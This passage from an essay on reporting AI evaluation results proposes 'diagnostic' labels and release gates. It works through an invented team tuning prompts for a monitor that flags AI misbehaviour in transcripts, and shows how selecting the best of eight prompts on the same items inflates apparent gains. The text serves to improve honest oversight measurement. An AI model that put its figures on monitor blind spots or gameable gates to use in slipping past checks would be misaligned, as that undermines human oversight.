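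Labels also need exact counts of a stated unit. Anthropic once reported that its model Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts. Readers can use that number to estimate that between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts can produce a bad response, but they can't work out the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine public reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count and an exact total.

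### A label for the running example

The monitor team could label its original result as follows. The label, like the example, is invented and follows no official format. It assumes, as some earlier calculations did, that half of the 60 transcripts contain misbehaviour.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Diagnostic. Improvement not tested. |
| Purpose | Find the monitor's errors and pick a revised prompt for further testing |
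| Items | 60 transcripts: 30 with misbehaviour, 30 harmless |
| Grading | Comparison with answers the team already knew |
| Result | Version 1: 45 correct. Selected prompt: 51 correct, with nine gains and three losses. |
| Variants tried | Eight new prompts, all scored on these transcripts |
| Score chosen on the same items? | Yes. If none of the eight were better than version 1, the best would still lead by about 6 points on average. |
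| Detectable difference | About 15 points with 80% power, for a single prompt written in advance |
| Permitted conclusions | Both prompts fail on six of these transcripts. The selected prompt corrects nine errors here and introduces three. It deserves a proper test. |
| Excluded conclusions | That the selected prompt is more accurate on new transcripts, that its true accuracy is 85%, that it catches more misbehaviour, or that the team can relax another safeguard |
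| Test that would support more | One run of both prompts on 620 unread transcripts, to detect a 5-point gain in accuracy. For a 5-point gain in detection, all 620 must contain misbehaviour. |

Authors are most likely to leave out the entry on selection, which is also the hardest for readers to reconstruct. A reader can calculate a margin of error from 51 out of 60, but can't tell from that score that the team tried seven other prompts. If the team had lost count of its attempts, it should have written "unknown, at least eight" instead of leaving the field blank, because readers tend to assume a blank means one.

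The conclusions a diagnostic label permits matter as much as those it excludes. A bare warning such as "preliminary" or "interpret with caution" applies equally to everything in a report, so it doesn't help the reader decide what to believe. The team has established that its new prompt misjudges three transcripts that version 1 got right, and a reader should be able to rely on that.

The label should be attached to a result, meaning one version of a tool run on one set of items, rather than to the dataset. Once the team has read the errors from its 620-transcript test, those transcripts are diagnostic for the next prompt, and permanently calling them a "held-out test set" would hide this change.

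### Keeping the label with the number

When someone copies a score from a report, they leave out the caveat in the limitations section. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example from a system called HELIX. The title of its paper refers to the joint evolution of a model and the software around it, but the HELIX researchers explain in the limitations section that they did not train an updated model. Someone who read only the title would wrongly think that they had.

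The monitor team therefore needs a short form of its label in each place from which people take numbers:

- **Title and summary.** "Error analysis of eight monitor prompts on 60 diagnostic transcripts" is accurate. "Improved prompt raises monitor accuracy to 85%" is not, even with a caveat on page nine.
- **Tables.** The status should have its own column, next to the score. A footnote disappears when someone copies the row.
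- **Charts.** The words "best of 8, chosen on these 60 items" should be inside the image. Diagnostic and held-out scores need different symbols, and no line should join them, since a line suggests a trend.
- **Data records.** The status, the number of variants and the identity of the items should be separate fields that a program can read.

The last of these may matter most, because databases now collect scores automatically. The system that Reuel and colleagues built takes results from leaderboards and from the output of common testing software. Such a system can keep a label only if the label is in a field and the database has a matching field. Their system already attaches its warnings to a specific measurement instead of a benchmark's name. In their example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem version, and a reader can trace the score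 to that level. The system could attach a diagnostic label to a measurement in the same way.

Any result that uses a diagnostic score should also be labelled diagnostic. This includes an average of a diagnostic score and a held-out one, and any ranking that includes the 85%. It also includes the 10-point gain, which the team got by subtracting one score from another.

Dhar and colleagues recommend putting a full evaluation card prominently on the page where people download the model, in the main folder of a code repository with a link from the introductory file, and in the documentation of any paid service. They also want each card to link to a form for challenging its claims and to name the people who must respond. The obvious challenge to a diagnostic label is that the team tried more variants than it listed.

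### Whether anyone would heed the labels

One objection to these labels is that authors may leave them out, and readers may ignore them and look only at the score.

Good evidence supports the first half of the objection. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted earlier kinds of evaluation documentation, partly because filling in another form duplicates work. Their figures on missing settings also support it. Authors also describe their work more broadly than they tested it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found such a gap in 30% of the self-described studies, and in 55% of those in the human-coded sample. Some of these gaps come from statements of motivation rather than false claims, but a hurried reader may not notice the difference.

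Medicine is the usual precedent for stricter reporting. Kaur writes that in early drug approvals, the absence of observed harm in small trials counted as evidence of safety, until failures such as thalidomide led to requirements for powered, preregistered trials. McCaslin and colleagues cite the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials as a standard that helped a field with similar problems. They also cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

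These episodes are good arguments for requiring evidence and disclosure, but much weaker evidence about the effect of labels. Thalidomide led to a rule about which trials a company must run, and in the Vioxx case the company withheld the warning, so doctors could not have heeded it. Neither case lets us compare readers who saw a clear label with readers who did not.

The surgical series discussed earlier are a closer parallel. Readers could see how few patients those series included, yet in 1995 Eypasch and colleagues still saw a need to warn against recommending a technique because one small series had no serious injuries. They evidently judged that printing the sample size had not been enough to prevent the wrong inference. This favours a label that states which conclusion the report doesn't support over one that only adds numbers, though it doesn't show that the longer label would work.

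There is little evidence about readers of AI evaluations. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, and reactions to the researchers' cards were generally positive. People who work on policy wanted short statements in plain language, so the cards' default view replaces lists of missing settings with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." These reactions don't show whether the cards help people make better decisions, and systematic tests with users have yet to be done.

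Researchers could run such a test cheaply by giving the monitor team's report to people who approve safety tools, with the label in half of the copies, and asking whether they would relax another safeguard. If 60% of readers without the label and 40% of readers with it said yes, a test with about 95 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also ask whether readers would investigate the three new errors, because a label that made people ignore real faults would be harmful.

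### Early warnings, weak tests and release gates

People may read "diagnostic" as "unreliable" and discount real failures. Suppose the team had found that its monitor failed on every Portuguese transcript it tried. Three verified examples would be reason enough to act without waiting for 620. The label should therefore restrict claims of safety and improvement much more tightly than reports of failure. A useful convention would be to list verified failures first, without any hedge about the sample, and to hedge only statements about how common they are.

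A team could also use the label as an excuse, marking every result as diagnostic to avoid the expense of a real test for years while still changing its monitor based on those results. Each report would be honest, but the decisions would depend on untested claims. Gao's rule helps by reducing what the developer may claim when evidence is missing, but it doesn't stop anyone from acting on the weaker claim. Managers could keep a list of the changes now in use that rest only on diagnostic results, with the date by which someone will run the test named on each label, so that they can see whether those tests are being run.

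Unlike a label, a gate blocks a decision until the evidence meets a standard set beforehand. If the team may switch prompts only after a significant gain on 620 held-out transcripts, a prompt that is no better than version 1 passes about 2.5% of the time. The gate also stops about one in five prompts that really are 5 points better.

Whether to use a label or a gate depends on the decision. A clear label is probably enough for swapping one prompt for another, since that change is easy to make and easy to reverse. Retiring a second safeguard because the monitor appears to have improved should require passing a gate that tests the detection rate, not overall accuracy.

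A gate that sets a minimum number of cases gives a developer who is two short a reason to find two more. Kaur warns of a subtler version in red teaming, where a whole campaign counts as one trial. Under a rule that requires 299 clean trials, a laboratory could run three campaigns of 100 prompts each, count the prompts as 300 trials and pass. Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

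A gate that relies on a clean test works badly for very rare harms. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean test can't double the odds that a model is acceptable if the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. An unacceptable model would pass a 100,000-trial test about 37% of the time at a harm rate of one in 100,000, and about 90% of the time at one in a million. Kaur concludes that evaluators have to base the decision on other kinds of evidence in these cases, and that they should declare this instead of asking for a larger benchmark.

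Labels and gates are more trustworthy when the developer doesn't administer them alone. Gao's program prevents a researcher from quietly upgrading a claim, but the same researcher chose its thresholds, a minimum of 40 cases and a required detection rate of 80%. The colleague who holds the monitor team's unread transcripts could also check the team's label, starting with the number of variants tried.

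While the team collects 620 transcripts, which may take six months, it can run both prompts and send a transcript to reviewers if either prompt raises an alarm. That way, it doesn't have to shelve the new prompt or adopt it on weak evidence. As long as reviewers can keep up, this arrangement cannot miss anything that version 1 would have caught. It will raise more false alarms, which the team can count from the first week.
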